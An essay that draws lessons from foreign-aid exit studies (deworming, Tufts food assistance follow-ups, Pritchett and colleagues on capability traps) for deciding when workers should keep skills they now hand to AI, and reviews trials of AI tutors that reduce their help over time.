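In the deworming case, parents needed only enough money and a reason to buy the drugs, so the exit did not fail for lack of skill. Likewise, a programmer may be able to work without AI but never do it because it takes longer and she sees no benefit, and more training would not change that.

Deworming's benefits to other people are a reason to continue the aid, but with AI, such benefits can be a reason for somebody to pay for unaided practice. A doctor who practises without AI gives up time and convenience, while most of the gain goes to patients she treats when the system is down and to trainees who learn from her. Doctors who decide for themselves how much to practise may therefore keep less skill than their patients would want. A hobbyist who forgets how to retouch photographs bears the loss himself, so he can decide whether it matters.

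The experiments also give some reason to doubt that easy measures will work. An employer that warns staff about deskilling, or asks them to promise to practise, might achieve as little as ICS Africa did with its lessons and promises. This is a guess from a very different setting, and a workplace trial could easily prove it wrong.

### The case for accepting reliance

The simplest reason to accept reliance is that AI improves the work, so practising without it makes results worse. This holds whether AI outperforms people or a person and AI together do better than either would alone.

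Keeping a skill also takes time. Two hours of unaided practice in a 40-hour week is 5% of a worker's time for each skill the employer wants to protect. Nobody can keep up every skill that AI might displace, so keeping one usually means letting another go. Green's position and Kremer and Miguel's overlap here, because free deworming might help a country towards independence by keeping children in school, even if the country never takes over the deworming. Likewise, a researcher who lets AI handle all her formatting may become more capable overall if she spends the time saved on designing experiments.

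Some skills also stop being useful, as open surgery may have for some surgeons trained in keyhole methods. In that case, the answer to Agou's question about whether people can do more on their own afterwards is clearly no, but that isn't a reason to do anything.

### The case for keeping a fallback

Fallback capability is the ability, kept in reserve, to do a task acceptably if the usual help fails. The most obvious reason to keep it is that AI systems go down, lose their funding or change their terms. An outage only matters if the work can't wait, so a firm that can postpone a report by two days doesn't need staff who can write it unaided. A second AI system may also cost less than maintaining human skill, provided the same fault wouldn't disable both.

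People may also have to catch the AI's mistakes while it is running. To do this well, they must notice its errors without overruling it too often when it is right. Their skill is then useful every working day, which can make it worth far more than skill kept only for outages. But if they check badly, the firm is paying for checking that makes the results worse.

Bargaining power is a less visible reason to end a reliance. Agou distinguishes governments that choose how to deal with outside lenders from those that must accept whatever terms they can get because they have no alternative. A company whose staff can't work without one AI product is in the second position when the provider raises its price. Being able to switch to a rival product would protect the company almost as well as being able to work without AI, so this argument is strongest where one provider dominates or switching is slow.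 Staff only need to work well enough without AI to make a threat to leave credible.

Finally, people value some abilities for their own sake. Someone may want to write her own letters or speak her grandmother's language, and a town may want a choir. Better AI doesn't weaken these reasons to keep an ability, because they never depended on people outperforming it.

### Sorting tasks into three groups

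These considerations suggest sorting tasks, rather than whole jobs, into three groups. A lawyer checks citations, reviews contracts and advises frightened clients, and there is no reason to treat these tasks alike.

| Group | When it fits | What to keep | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely fully | The work can wait or has another backup, and people add little by checking it | Nothing beyond knowing how to get the work done another way | Formatting references |
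| Keep a fallback | Losing the AI, or missing its errors, would do serious harm before anyone could relearn the task | Acceptable unaided performance, perhaps in only some of the staff | Examining a bowel for growths |
| Keep full human skill | People value the ability itself, or need it in order to learn or judge other things | The level people would reach if AI did not exist | A child learning to read |

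It helps to check first whether any of the reasons for full human skill applies to the task, because a calculation about outages will miss them. If none applies, the next questions are what would happen if the AI stopped tomorrow and what would happen if it were wrong and nobody noticed. If both outcomes are tolerable, the task can go in the first group.

The same task may belong in different groups for different people. An accountant can leave arithmetic to software, but a nine-year-old who does so may struggle with algebra later. An organisation can let a skill go if it could retrain people in a week, but should be much more careful if the last people able to teach it are about to retire. The sorting will also go out of date as AI systems change, so somebody has to repeat it.

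### A worked example

For the middle group, the question is how much practice a fallback is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an endoscopy unit detects lesions in 32% of procedures with AI. Without it, the unit's doctors detect them in 28% if they keep up their skill and in 22% if they lose it. The AI is unavailable for 5% of procedures, and those procedures can't be postponed.

To keep up their skill, the doctors do a share x of all procedures without AI while the AI is available. Each of those procedures lowers the chance of a detection by 32 − 28 = 4 percentage points. In return, detection is 28 − 22 = 6 points higher whenever the AI is absent. Practice pays if its cost is less than its benefit:

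0.04x < 0.05 × 0.06

x < 0.075

Practicing without the AI increases total detections only if it takes up less than 7.5% of procedures. The AI is unavailable for 50 of every 1,000 procedures, and keeping up the skill to work without it leads to 3 more detections in those 50. Doing 75 procedures without the AI for practice means 3 fewer detections, which cancels the gain.

At most, doctors can do 7.5% of procedures unaided before the unit loses more detections than it gains. If they can keep their skill by doing 3% unaided, the unit comes out 1.8 detections ahead per 1,000. If they need 10%, it comes out 1 behind, and should look for a kind of practice that misses fewer detections or accept the loss of skill. To find out how much practice is enough, the unit would have to test doctors' unaided skill. Those tests would also show whether the skill fades at all, which the colonoscopy studies didn't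 settle.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the ceiling a long way:

| Assumption changed | Practice pays below |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% of procedures |
| AI absent in 1% of procedures | 1.5% |
| AI absent in 20% of procedures | 30% |
| AI detects lesions in 40% of procedures | 2.5% |
| Loss of skill also cuts detection with AI from 32% to 31% | about 31% |

**Longer outages** raise the ceiling in proportion, but the pattern of absence matters as well as the total. If the AI is unavailable for one procedure in 20 throughout the year, those procedures count as practice and the unit may need no more. If it is instead unavailable for 18 days in a row, doctors start the outage without recent practice. In an outage of several months, they would probably regain some skill as they worked, so multiplying the 6-point gap by the whole period would overstate the benefit of earlier practice.

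**Catching the AI's errors** has the largest effect in the table. Suppose a doctor who has lost her skill no longer spots some of the lesions that the AI misses, and detection with AI falls by one percentage point. Keeping up her skill then yields 9.5 more detections per 1,000 procedures while the AI is working, in addition to the 3 when it is absent. Dividing the total of 12.5 by 0.04 gives a ceiling of about 312 practice procedures per 1,000. Even if the AI never failed, practice would be worthwhile for up to 25% of procedures. A unit that maintains human skill only to cover outages could therefore do far too little practice, and it should measure whether its doctors add anything to the AI before deciding how much practice they need.

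Simulator practice avoids the detections lost to unaided practice, because doctors still use AI in every real examination. If doctors can train in spare time, almost any amount that works is worthwhile. But if the unit cancels appointments to make room and never reschedules them, each cancelled procedure means 0.32 fewer detections, eight times the loss from doing that procedure without AI. The 3 detections gained would then offset only about 9 cancelled procedures per 1,000. Simulators are the better choice when a short session teaches as much as many real examinations, or when the unit can fit the sessions in without cancelling appointments.

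The unit could also maintain the skill in only half of its doctors and have them do every procedure when the AI is unavailable. Each of them could then do up to 15% of their own procedures unaided before the drawbacks outweighed the benefit, and that larger share may give them enough practice. The arrangement fails if none of these doctors is on duty when the AI goes down.

All these calculations give a detection the same value whichever patient it helps. But when doctors practice without AI, the patients they examine face a higher risk of a missed detection, while the benefit goes to patients who come in during an outage. For that reason, a unit might reasonably stay well below its ceiling and tell patients when it chooses to leave the AI off.

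## What must be in place before support ends

Before an aid agency leaves, it can train a village committee to run a water system, but the committee also needs money for repairs, and the villagers have to want the water enough to pay for it. Similarly, an endoscopy unit that wants its doctors to stay skilled at working without AI has to give them time and a reason to practice.

Rogers and Macías thought that only a return visit could show whether an exit had worked. Beatrice Rogers later made such visits with her colleague Jennifer Coates. *Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2015) reports that their team at Tufts University followed 12 American food assistance projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya for two to three years after the projects ended.

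### How the Tufts study worked

Six charities ran the projects with food and money from USAID. They trained volunteer health workers, set up committees to manage water supplies and taught farmers to grow and sell new crops. They often gave people food for taking part. For example, mothers who brought their children to be weighed could take home a ration.

The researchers interviewed former project staff, volunteers, farmers and officials around the time each project ended, and again one and two years later. Honduras and India had only two full rounds. The overthrow of Honduras's president prevented the first visit there, so the team telephoned key staff instead. Administrative and funding limits ruled out a third round in India. The team also repeated each project's final survey, with the same questions, three years after exit in Kenya and two years after exit elsewhere.

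The study has no randomised comparison group, because USAID had not required the charities to set one up. Drought may therefore explain some of the losses in Kenya, and new government programmes some of the gains in Bolivia. The team also could not return to the same households, because the final surveys had not recorded which ones took part.

Rogers and Coates count a result as sustained if it did not change by a statistically significant amount, which is a generous test when the data are noisy. In one part of Bolivia, average potato yields fell from 9,088 to 3,866 kilograms per hectare, and this still counted as sustained. Large, clear changes are more informative.

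### Results at exit did not predict lasting benefit

| Measure | Project | At exit | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households using the farming methods taught | ADRA, Honduras | 96.1% | 9.4% |
| Households washing hands | ADRA, Honduras | 89.9% | 17.1% |
| Households selling crops | ADRA, Honduras | 87.1% | 49.4% |
| Households selling crops | World Vision, Honduras | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| Households with an improved latrine | Food for the Hungry, Bolivia | 38.2% | 72.0% |
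| Mothers feeding babies only breast milk | CARE, Kenya | 37.1% | 60.7% |

When their projects in Honduras ended, ADRA (an Adventist charity) seemed to have done much better than World Vision at getting farmers to sell their crops. Two years later, World Vision was slightly ahead. ADRA had supplied free transport and marketing until it left, so the 87% of its farmers who were selling crops at that point partly reflected the charity's own work. World Vision's farmers had spent at least a year selling on their own while the charity was still there to help. The comparison involves only two projects, though, and World Vision's area also grew coffee, which fetched a good price in 2011.

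Some benefits lasted better than others. The share of children who were too short for their age held steady or fell in 10 of the 11 projects with figures. The charities had also taught mothers to keep feeding sick children, but this became less common in 9 of 10 projects. Rogers and Coates found that larger gains at exit were no more likely to last than smaller ones. Donors nevertheless judged the charities on the final survey, which gave the charities a reason to keep helping until the last day.

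### Resources, capacity and motivation

After the first interviews, the team suspected that a service would last only if three conditions held before the project ended:

- **Resources:** a replacement for whatever the project had supplied, such as money, materials or refresher training.
- **Capacity:** the technical and managerial skill to do the work, and a way to pass it on when people leave.
- **Motivation:** a reason to provide or use the service that doesn't depend on the project.

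In the later rounds, the team found no project that lasted without all three. Testing the idea on the same projects that had suggested it weakens this evidence. Comparisons within a single project are more persuasive, and the water committees allow one.

**Piped water** continued to flow in Bolivia and Honduras after the charities left. Households valued having a tap at home and paid fees that covered maintenance, and the committees had learned to repair the pipes and manage the money. Among the six projects in these countries with figures, access to an improved water source rose in four, stayed about the same in one, and fell from 99.3% to 92.3% in the other.

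In Kenya the charities also set up committees and fees, but people had to walk to a borehole, and in some areas the supply was unreliable or increasingly salty. Many stopped paying because they did not want poor water, and training a committee to collect fees could not change that.

**Water testing** stopped, even though the committees in Bolivia and Honduras could afford it and knew how to arrange it. The charities had organised the tests themselves until they left, then advised the committees to hire somebody. Households saw no need to treat water that looked clean, and they disliked the taste of chlorine. Bad management is an unlikely explanation, because the same committees kept the water running. Everywhere, the committees lacked a reason to test and had never practised arranging it, so it is harder to tell which of the two explains why testing stopped.

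**Savings groups** did best of all in Kenya. CARE helped existing community organisations to pool their members' savings and lend the money out, but added no money of its own. Coates, Kegode and colleagues describe a year of training in bylaws, loan disputes and the regular rotation of leaders in *Sustaining Development*, the Kenyan part of the study. The groups then ran themselves long before CARE left, and paid local trainers when they wanted more help. After the project ended, most members stayed in and borrowing increased.

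These groups met all three conditions by design, since members supplied the money, learned by running the group and shared the profits. But CARE had chosen existing organisations, which were probably better run than most, and few public services can offer their users a profit.

**Health workers** had much less to sustain their work. The charities in Kenya expected volunteers to continue out of goodwill, supervised by the health ministry. Most said they still served their communities, but they spent far less time doing so. They could not replace scales and growth charts, and mothers lost interest once the volunteers had no food or new advice to offer.

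### What happened when the free food ended

Attendance at the weighing sessions fell sharply in several places when the rations stopped. In the part of Kenya where ADRA worked, it fell from 90.5% of mothers at the end of the project to 63.5% three years later. In Honduras it fell by 11 to 21 percentage points.

The experience of Food for the Hungry, another charity in Kenya, is better evidence that the food mattered. Attendance in its area fell steeply after the rations stopped, then recovered when food returned during a drought. Interviews revealed this drop, but a single follow-up survey would have missed it, because attendance was 95.8% at exit and back up to 91.3% at follow-up.

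Rogers and Coates argue that Bolivia avoided such a fall because the government began paying mothers to attend check-ups just as the food aid ended. Attendance did hold up better there overall, rising by 3 points in one area and falling by 4 to 17 points in the others. But the payments may explain less than Rogers and Coates suggest, because about 75% of mothers received them in Save the Children's area, where attendance fell the most, and only a little over half received them in CARE's area, where it rose.

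Whether people charged from the start also mattered. In Kenya, ADRA trained people to treat animals and told them to charge straight away, and their customers kept paying after the project ended. ADRA also trained farmers to advise their neighbours, but had them start charging only when it left. The neighbours were used to free advice and refused to pay.

### Links to other institutions

A service that can't sustain itself needs a link to a body that will support it, such as a health ministry that supervises volunteers or a company that buys a crop. In Honduras, all the communities had a project health worker when the project ended. Two years later, a project health worker was still active in 90% to 97% of the communities with a government health programme, compared with 47% to 62% of those without one. The government may have placed its programme in communities that were easier to serve,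 so the link probably accounts for only part of the difference.

The water committees did well without such links. They avoided local governments for fear that officials would spend the fees on something else.

A link only helps if the partner has resources, capacity and motivation. Kenya's health ministry had too few staff and too little money at the local level to supervise the volunteers, and some officials did not know that the charities expected them to. In India, Catholic Relief Services hoped the government would take over the meals it had been supplying to private schools. The government had the money and already ran a school meals programme, but it had never agreed to include these schools and declined to do so.

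The partner's role before the exit may also matter. In Kenya, ADRA gave government agricultural officers what Coates and colleagues call "ceremonial, rather than substantive, roles" in its training, while CARE worked with the agriculture ministry throughout. After the exits, the ministry gave more support to CARE's farmer associations and none to ADRA's. The drought that had hit ADRA's area seems unlikely to explain why officials stayed away altogether.

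A link to government services can fail even after it has been tested. World Vision and Save the Children had their Honduran health workers cooperating with government clinics before the charities left. In the second year after that, the government ran out of money for the workers' travel, and the links broke down.

### Why capacity building often leaves no capacity

In foreign aid, capacity building means training people and strengthening organisations so that they can do the work themselves. In the Tufts projects, the training often succeeded. Health workers and farmers generally remembered what they had learned, but stopped using it because they lacked supplies, pay or customers, which more training would not have provided.

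The same thing can happen to a whole school system. In 1996 researchers visiting rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, new teachers and teacher training. Enrolment rose, but when researchers returned in 2008 their preliminary figure was again 48%. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) use this and other cases to ask how governments and donors can pursue reform for decades without making the state more capable.

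**Isomorphic mimicry** means adopting the form of a working organisation without its function. Researchers cite Mozambique's public finances as an example. With donor support, Mozambique rewrote its budget laws and installed a modern computer system to manage government money. By the donors' own assessment, its public finance system then ranked above that of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius.

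Mozambique averaged a B on the parts of the assessment that covered laws and procedures, and a C on the parts that covered how officials applied them. Budget documents were exemplary, but reports on spending from clinics, schools and other services were weak or missing. Officials said that the system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

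A one-grade gap does not prove the reform was empty, and money moved through the new system more efficiently than before. Copying a practice can also work when following the steps produces most of the benefit. People who wash their hands spread fewer infections even if they don't know why. Mimicry is riskier in work such as teaching or managing a budget, where results depend on many people's daily judgement.

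Organisations keep imitating the appearance of successful organisations elsewhere because doing so often wins support more quickly than getting results. Donors make this easier when they count training sessions held or laws passed, since a government can deliver both without improving any service.

### Tasks that break a weak system

**Premature load bearing** means giving a weak system tasks that break it. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) compares it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge, which leaves the builders further from finishing than if they had kept the truck off.

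In this account, an organisation's capability depends on the stress its staff are under, meaning the gap between what the job requires and what serves their own interests. Some organisations do well when stress is low but collapse when it is moderate, while others never do very well but keep working as stress rises.

Customs duty is one example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trader imports goods worth $10,000. At a flat tariff of 5% she owes $500, so evading it is worth at most $500. At 40% she owes $4,000 and can afford a much larger bribe. If the rules also exempt goods for certain uses, an official can let her off by recording a use that nobody will check. The official may already know the rules perfectly, in which case teaching him the rules again won't help.

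Once enough officials take bribes, the honest ones have less reason to hold out, and the office may become an organisation for collecting bribes. A government might respond with better rules, more training or more money, but the office would fail again because it would still be under the same stress. Pritchett and colleagues think a simpler tariff that the office could enforce would often be wiser, but reformers find it unattractive because it looks less modern. Pritchett and colleagues call the sudden collapse a conjecture and have not measured where the breaking point lies.

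### How slowly state capability grows

Exit plans often assume that a weak ministry will be strong enough to take over within a few years. Pritchett and colleagues test that hope with some simple arithmetic. They put countries' scores for government effectiveness in 2008 on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), and assume that each country was at Somalia's level when it became independent. Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years of independence:

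average gain = (2.5 − 1)/60 = 0.025 points a year

time to reach Singapore's level = (10 − 2.5)/0.025 = 300 years

Averaged over three such indicators, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years.

Most countries probably began above Somalia's level, the starting point used in the calculation, so they have gained less than it implies and their true pace is slower still. But the method also uses average past progress as a limit on how fast a country can improve. Singapore itself became independent in 1965 and was at the top of the scale 43 years later. The estimates also vary widely by indicator. Haiti would need 583 years on one and 4,080 on another. Pritchett and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

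Their more hopeful calculation is more useful for planning an exit. If Haiti improved as fast as the 20 fastest-improving countries did between 1998 and 2008, it would still take about 14 years to reach the level of the median developing country. The food assistance projects typically ran for five years, so an exit that depends on turning a weak ministry into an average one in that time is very likely to fail.

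### Outsiders who do the work

When a government can't carry out a project, donors may set up a separate office with its own staff or pay a charity to do the job. The project then succeeds, but the ministry learns little from it. Pritchett and colleagues call this cocooning, and note that it often uses so much money and scarce expertise that a government could never copy it nationwide. A donor can therefore run many successful projects in a sector without the sector improving.

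They give no figures on how often outside experts replace local staff in this way, but the Tufts study has concrete examples. The charities that arranged the water tests and ADRA, which provided free marketing in Honduras, did work that local people would soon have to do themselves, and they got good results while they were there.

In Kenya, CARE's staff instead did a little less of the rice farmers' negotiating over prices and contracts at each harvest, and the farmers kept their buyers after CARE left. The vegetable growers it supported had less time to practise and did worse. But the rice farmers also had the advantage of already belonging to cooperatives, and they could wait for a better price because rice keeps much longer than vegetables.

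### Paying for results, and its limits

As an alternative, Pritchett and colleagues point to Cash on Delivery aid, a proposal by Birdsall and Savedoff. The donor and the government agree on a result, such as a number of children who can read. The government chooses how to achieve it, a third party checks the result, and the donor pays afterwards. The government would earn nothing for copying another country's laws unless more children learned to read, and foreign experts would be worth hiring only if they helped achieve that.

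In related work, they call a broader approach problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials start with a problem they recognise themselves, try a small change, and adjust it based on the results. This would address the complaint from Mozambique that nobody had asked officials what they needed. Pritchett and colleagues also observe that well-run countries organise themselves in very different ways. For instance, Dutch schools perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries in a system that pays for pupils to attend a school of their choice. This variety is a reason not to copy one model, but it doesn't show that trial and error would work better.

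The Tufts study weakly supports paying by results. In India, health workers paid only for specific achievements, such as immunisations and hospital births, performed more consistently than childcare workers on a fixed salary. However, the two groups did different jobs, and good advice is harder to count than immunisations.

The study also suggests how paying for results could go wrong. A donor paying for crop sales at exit would have rewarded ADRA in Honduras, where sales later fell by nearly half. A donor paying for school enrolment in India would have missed the absent teachers. Payment would have to depend on the right result, measured after the help had ended. Even then, a poor government may not be able to spend the money first and wait for repayment. In 2012 Pritchett and colleagues were unsure whether donors would accept the scheme, since many would rather fund a recognised method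 than risk being linked to a failure.

### Five checks before people work without AI

The aid cases suggest some checks for an organisation that has decided its staff should keep a skill they now use AI for. These checks are inferences, so they are ideas for an employer to try out. The table lists each check beside the kind of evidence that mimicry would produce.

| Check | Looks sufficient on paper | Better evidence |
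|---|---|---|
| Staff time | A policy that encourages manual work | Targets that leave room for it |
| Tested skill | A completed course | Recent results on unaided tasks |
| A reason to practise | A warning about deskilling | Staff still practise when nobody reminds them |
| Access to experts | A name on a contact list | Someone who still does the task without AI and has time to help |
| Human review | A signature on every output | A reviewer who catches errors and whose rejections stand |

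An HIV programme in India scored readiness on a scale before its handover, and a firm could score these checks the same way. But the firm shouldn't rely on the average score, because one missing condition may be enough to cause failure even when the others are met. Testing stopped even though the water committees had money and skill to spare for it.

**Time is the easiest condition to promise and then forget.** Suppose ten people in an insurance office each handle 20 claims a day with AI and could handle 8 without it. It would be premature load bearing if the manager switched the AI off for a day but still wanted 200 claims, because each person would have less than half the time a careful claim needs. They would probably skip checks, and the manager may wrongly conclude that they have lost their skill.

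The manager could instead ask each person to do two claims a day by hand. That takes a quarter of the day and leaves time for 15 claims with AI, so the office handles 170 claims a day instead of 200. If the firm can't accept a 15% fall in output, it should admit that it hasn't provided time for practice, and look for a form of practice that takes less time or have fewer people keep up the skill.

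**A test of unaided skill measures only capacity.** Kenya's health workers remembered their training but still cut back their work. A firm whose staff do well on the tests described earlier could likewise find that none of them are willing to work without AI when they need to.

**Motivation may be weakest when the AI's work looks good.** Bolivian households saw no reason to test clear water. A manager may likewise see no reason to pay for checks on a fluent report, even if it contains a serious mistake, and the staff may agree. Showing them errors the AI has made in their own files might persuade them. Counting practice towards promotion would be a stronger incentive, if the firm keeps doing so when work gets busy.

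**An expert has to be available as well as skilled.** If the only person who can review a contract unaided is already answering questions from 60 colleagues, she is in a similar position to Kenya's health ministry. The firm can test whether she is available by having staff ask for her help during an ordinary week. It should also check that she isn't passing their questions to the same AI.

**A human reviewer needs the power to reject an output, and has to use it.** A firm that requires a person to approve everything its AI produces may appear to have human oversight. But a reviewer who must approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and more training won't increase that time.

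A reviewer's record of rejections is informative only when it is long enough. Suppose 2% of the outputs contain a serious error. The chance that 50 in a row contain none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a reviewer who has approved 50 in a row may have missed nothing. The chance that 500 in a row contain none is about 1 in 24,000, so a reviewer who has approved 500 in a row has almost certainly let errors through.

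A high rejection rate doesn't prove that she is careful either, because she could reject outputs at random. The firm can plant known errors among the outputs, then count how many she catches and how many good outputs she rejects. For each rejection, it should also check whether somebody corrected the output, whether a manager overruled her, and whether the time she spent on the rejection made her miss a target.

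## Designing AI help that leaves people more able

An AI assistant could gradually reduce its help while someone is using it, much as CARE's staff did with the rice farmers in Kenya. Teachers call this fading, which means removing help step by step as a learner becomes able to do without it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't reduce its help over time, so it will write a user's hundredth contract summary just as it wrote the first.

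Anyone designing an AI assistant that people should need less over time has five choices to make. Researchers have tested some much better than others.

| Choice | Option meant to build ability | Evidence on later unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | The person tries before getting help | A correlation, and a small trial that put a price on help |
| Kind of help | Hints instead of answers | A large school trial, in which hints avoided a loss but produced no gain |
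| What brings more help | A failed attempt | A one-class experiment with a small, uncertain effect |
| What brings less help | A successful attempt | A trial of an AI tutor that did not test unaided work |
| When the person works alone | At a set point, with the help switched off | Software tests without any learners |

### A trial of two AI tutors in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered some 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the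 practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

The groups differed only in how they practised. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups, and the school had already placed students in those classes at random. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, which was given the problem and instructed to help the student solve it. The last group had a tutor running on the same model, with much longer instructions that included the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected. The tutor was instructed to ask for the student's own work before helping, to begin with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution.

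| Practice arm | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The figure for each AI group is the average for students without AI plus the tool's estimated effect. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI and 17% worse in the exam. Students with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, with a margin of error from roughly 9% worse to 7% better.

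The tutor therefore prevented a loss, but it didn't leave students more able than a textbook would have. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning, since the tutor more than doubled them without improving exam results. AI also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but not in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether the plain chatbot harmed students because its wrong answers misled them or because they copied its answers without thinking. Students' most common message was a request for the answer. When the researchers sent that request ten times for each problem, the chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores on the affected problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. This suggests that copying caused most of the harm, although there was weak evidence that arithmetic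 errors carried over to the exam.

The trial can't show which part of the tutor's instructions protected students, because it tested the correct solutions, the requests for students' work and the hints together. Models have also become far better at school maths since 2023, so a plain chatbot would now mislead fewer students, but copying from it would earn more marks. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the differences lasted.

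### Whether the person tries first

People who ask for help immediately may never find out what they could have done alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 124 adults solving logic puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to put six objects in order according to five rules. They first worked alone, then had a 20-minute session in which some could ask a simulated AI for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object.

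Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked the AI for help, depending on their group. A control group had no AI. People made 6.7 requests on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger one, though with groups of about 40 this difference could easily be due to chance.

In the final unaided round, the three groups were equally accurate but differed in speed. People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group and 87 for those who had received expensive help. The groups had started at about the same level, so cheap help probably slowed people's learning. The evidence is weaker when speed and accuracy are combined into one score. On that score, the cheap-help group improved less than the controls, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical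 test.

The researchers also measured how long people worked before asking for help. If someone spends 100 seconds on a puzzle and first asks for help after 60, their solo share is 60%. Among people of similar starting ability, those with a higher solo share gained more skill, while the number of requests made no difference. One extra minute of solo work in the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round.

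This suggests that someone who struggles for a while and then asks five questions may learn more than someone who asks one question immediately. But people chose when to ask, and those who waited may have been keener on puzzles. The estimate was also barely distinguishable from zero. A better test would randomly assign half of the users to wait before they could ask.

Wu and colleagues suggest that assistants could encourage a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints. Charging for hints is another way to make people try first, but it might deter the people who are most stuck. The Kenyan deworming fee similarly failed to direct the drugs to the sickest children.

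### Hints or answers

Later studies complicate the case for hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates randomly given access to AI while learning a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test than those without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Part of the benefit came from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

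The Turkish students were practising methods their teachers had already shown them, so a finished answer replaced the work that would have taught them something. Someone trying to understand an unfamiliar topic may need a direct explanation. This may be why the two studies had different results, though they also differed in age group, subject and test. The contrast still suggests that an assistant should explain freely and be more careful about doing exercises for people.

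The best result for guided help comes from an AI supervised by a person. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools by Google DeepMind's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. When a student got a question wrong, the platform opened a text chat, which was randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Students then answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after AI-drafted help, 60.7% after purely human help and 56.2% after seeing only a fixed written hint. The margins of error for the two kinds of chat overlap, so the AI may have been no better than the human tutor.

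Besides catching errors, the human tutors adjusted the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating the student, which accounted for 44% of their changes to the AI's messages. One tutor said that frustrated students often lost interest in the question completely. Giving hints for too long can therefore be counterproductive.

Students may also dislike being questioned by software that could obviously tell them the answer. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026) randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI teaching assistants. The assistants differed in whether they led students towards an answer through Socratic questioning and in how much of the problem and the student's work they could see. Students gave the worst ratings to the Socratic assistant that could see everything. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that restricting an assistant doesn't automatically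 make it better for learning.

### What brings more help, and what brings less

Many tutoring tools set the amount of help in advance. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025), for instance, describes a programming tool that allows five hints per question and lets students choose between hints about planning, debugging and improving their code. A limit like this discourages students from asking constantly, but a student who is completely lost gets the same number of hints as one who has nearly solved the problem.

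Help can instead depend on what the person does. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that gives more help after a failure and less after a success. It breaks a task into the decisions the program depends on, such as whether to apply a surcharge before or after a discount. For each decision it has three levels of help:

- **Level 1** names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
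- **Level 2** asks the same question with a specific hint.
- **Level 3** works through a smaller example with the same structure and asks the person to apply it.

In simplified form, the rule is:

1. Start at level 1 on the first unsettled decision.
2. If the person's attempt fails, go up one level and ask again.
3. If it succeeds, go back to level 1 and move to the next unsettled decision.
4. If an attempt at level 3 fails, give the answer to that decision only, then go back to level 1 for the next one.

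Suppose someone writing a program to calculate bus fares has three decisions to make. Her six attempts are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong and right.

| Attempt | Decision | Help given | Result | What the tutor does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order of discount and surcharge | Level 1 | Wrong | Goes up to level 2 |
| 2 | Order of discount and surcharge | Level 2 | Right | Returns to level 1, next decision |
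| 3 | Whether 9:00 exactly is peak time | Level 1 | Wrong | Goes up to level 2 |
| 4 | Whether 9:00 exactly is peak time | Level 2 | Wrong | Goes up to level 3 |
| 5 | Whether 9:00 exactly is peak time | Level 3 | Wrong | Gives this answer, returns to level 1 |
| 6 | What to do with an impossible age | Level 1 | Right | All decisions settled |

She made two of the three decisions herself. A plain assistant would have made all three for her if she had asked, and a tutor that only asked questions could have left her stuck at attempt 5 until she gave up.

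Hou and colleagues compared their tutor with both alternatives. Each of 131 adults did three Python tasks, using a different tutor for each task.

| Measure | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Adjusts its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the user's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
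| Sessions in which the tutor gave away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Effort spent on the approach, out of 5 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

The adjusting tutor did much of the work, but one piece at a time, and usually after the user had made the decision behind that piece. Users reported putting as much effort into the approach as with the tutor that only asked questions, and feeling less frustrated. A tool can apparently do much of the typing for people who are still doing the thinking themselves.

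These results don't show that people learned more, because the researchers analysed only people who completed all three tasks and didn't test anyone later without a tutor. Users felt they understood their solutions better with the adjusting tutor than with the question-only one, but students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning, which is a reason to distrust such ratings.

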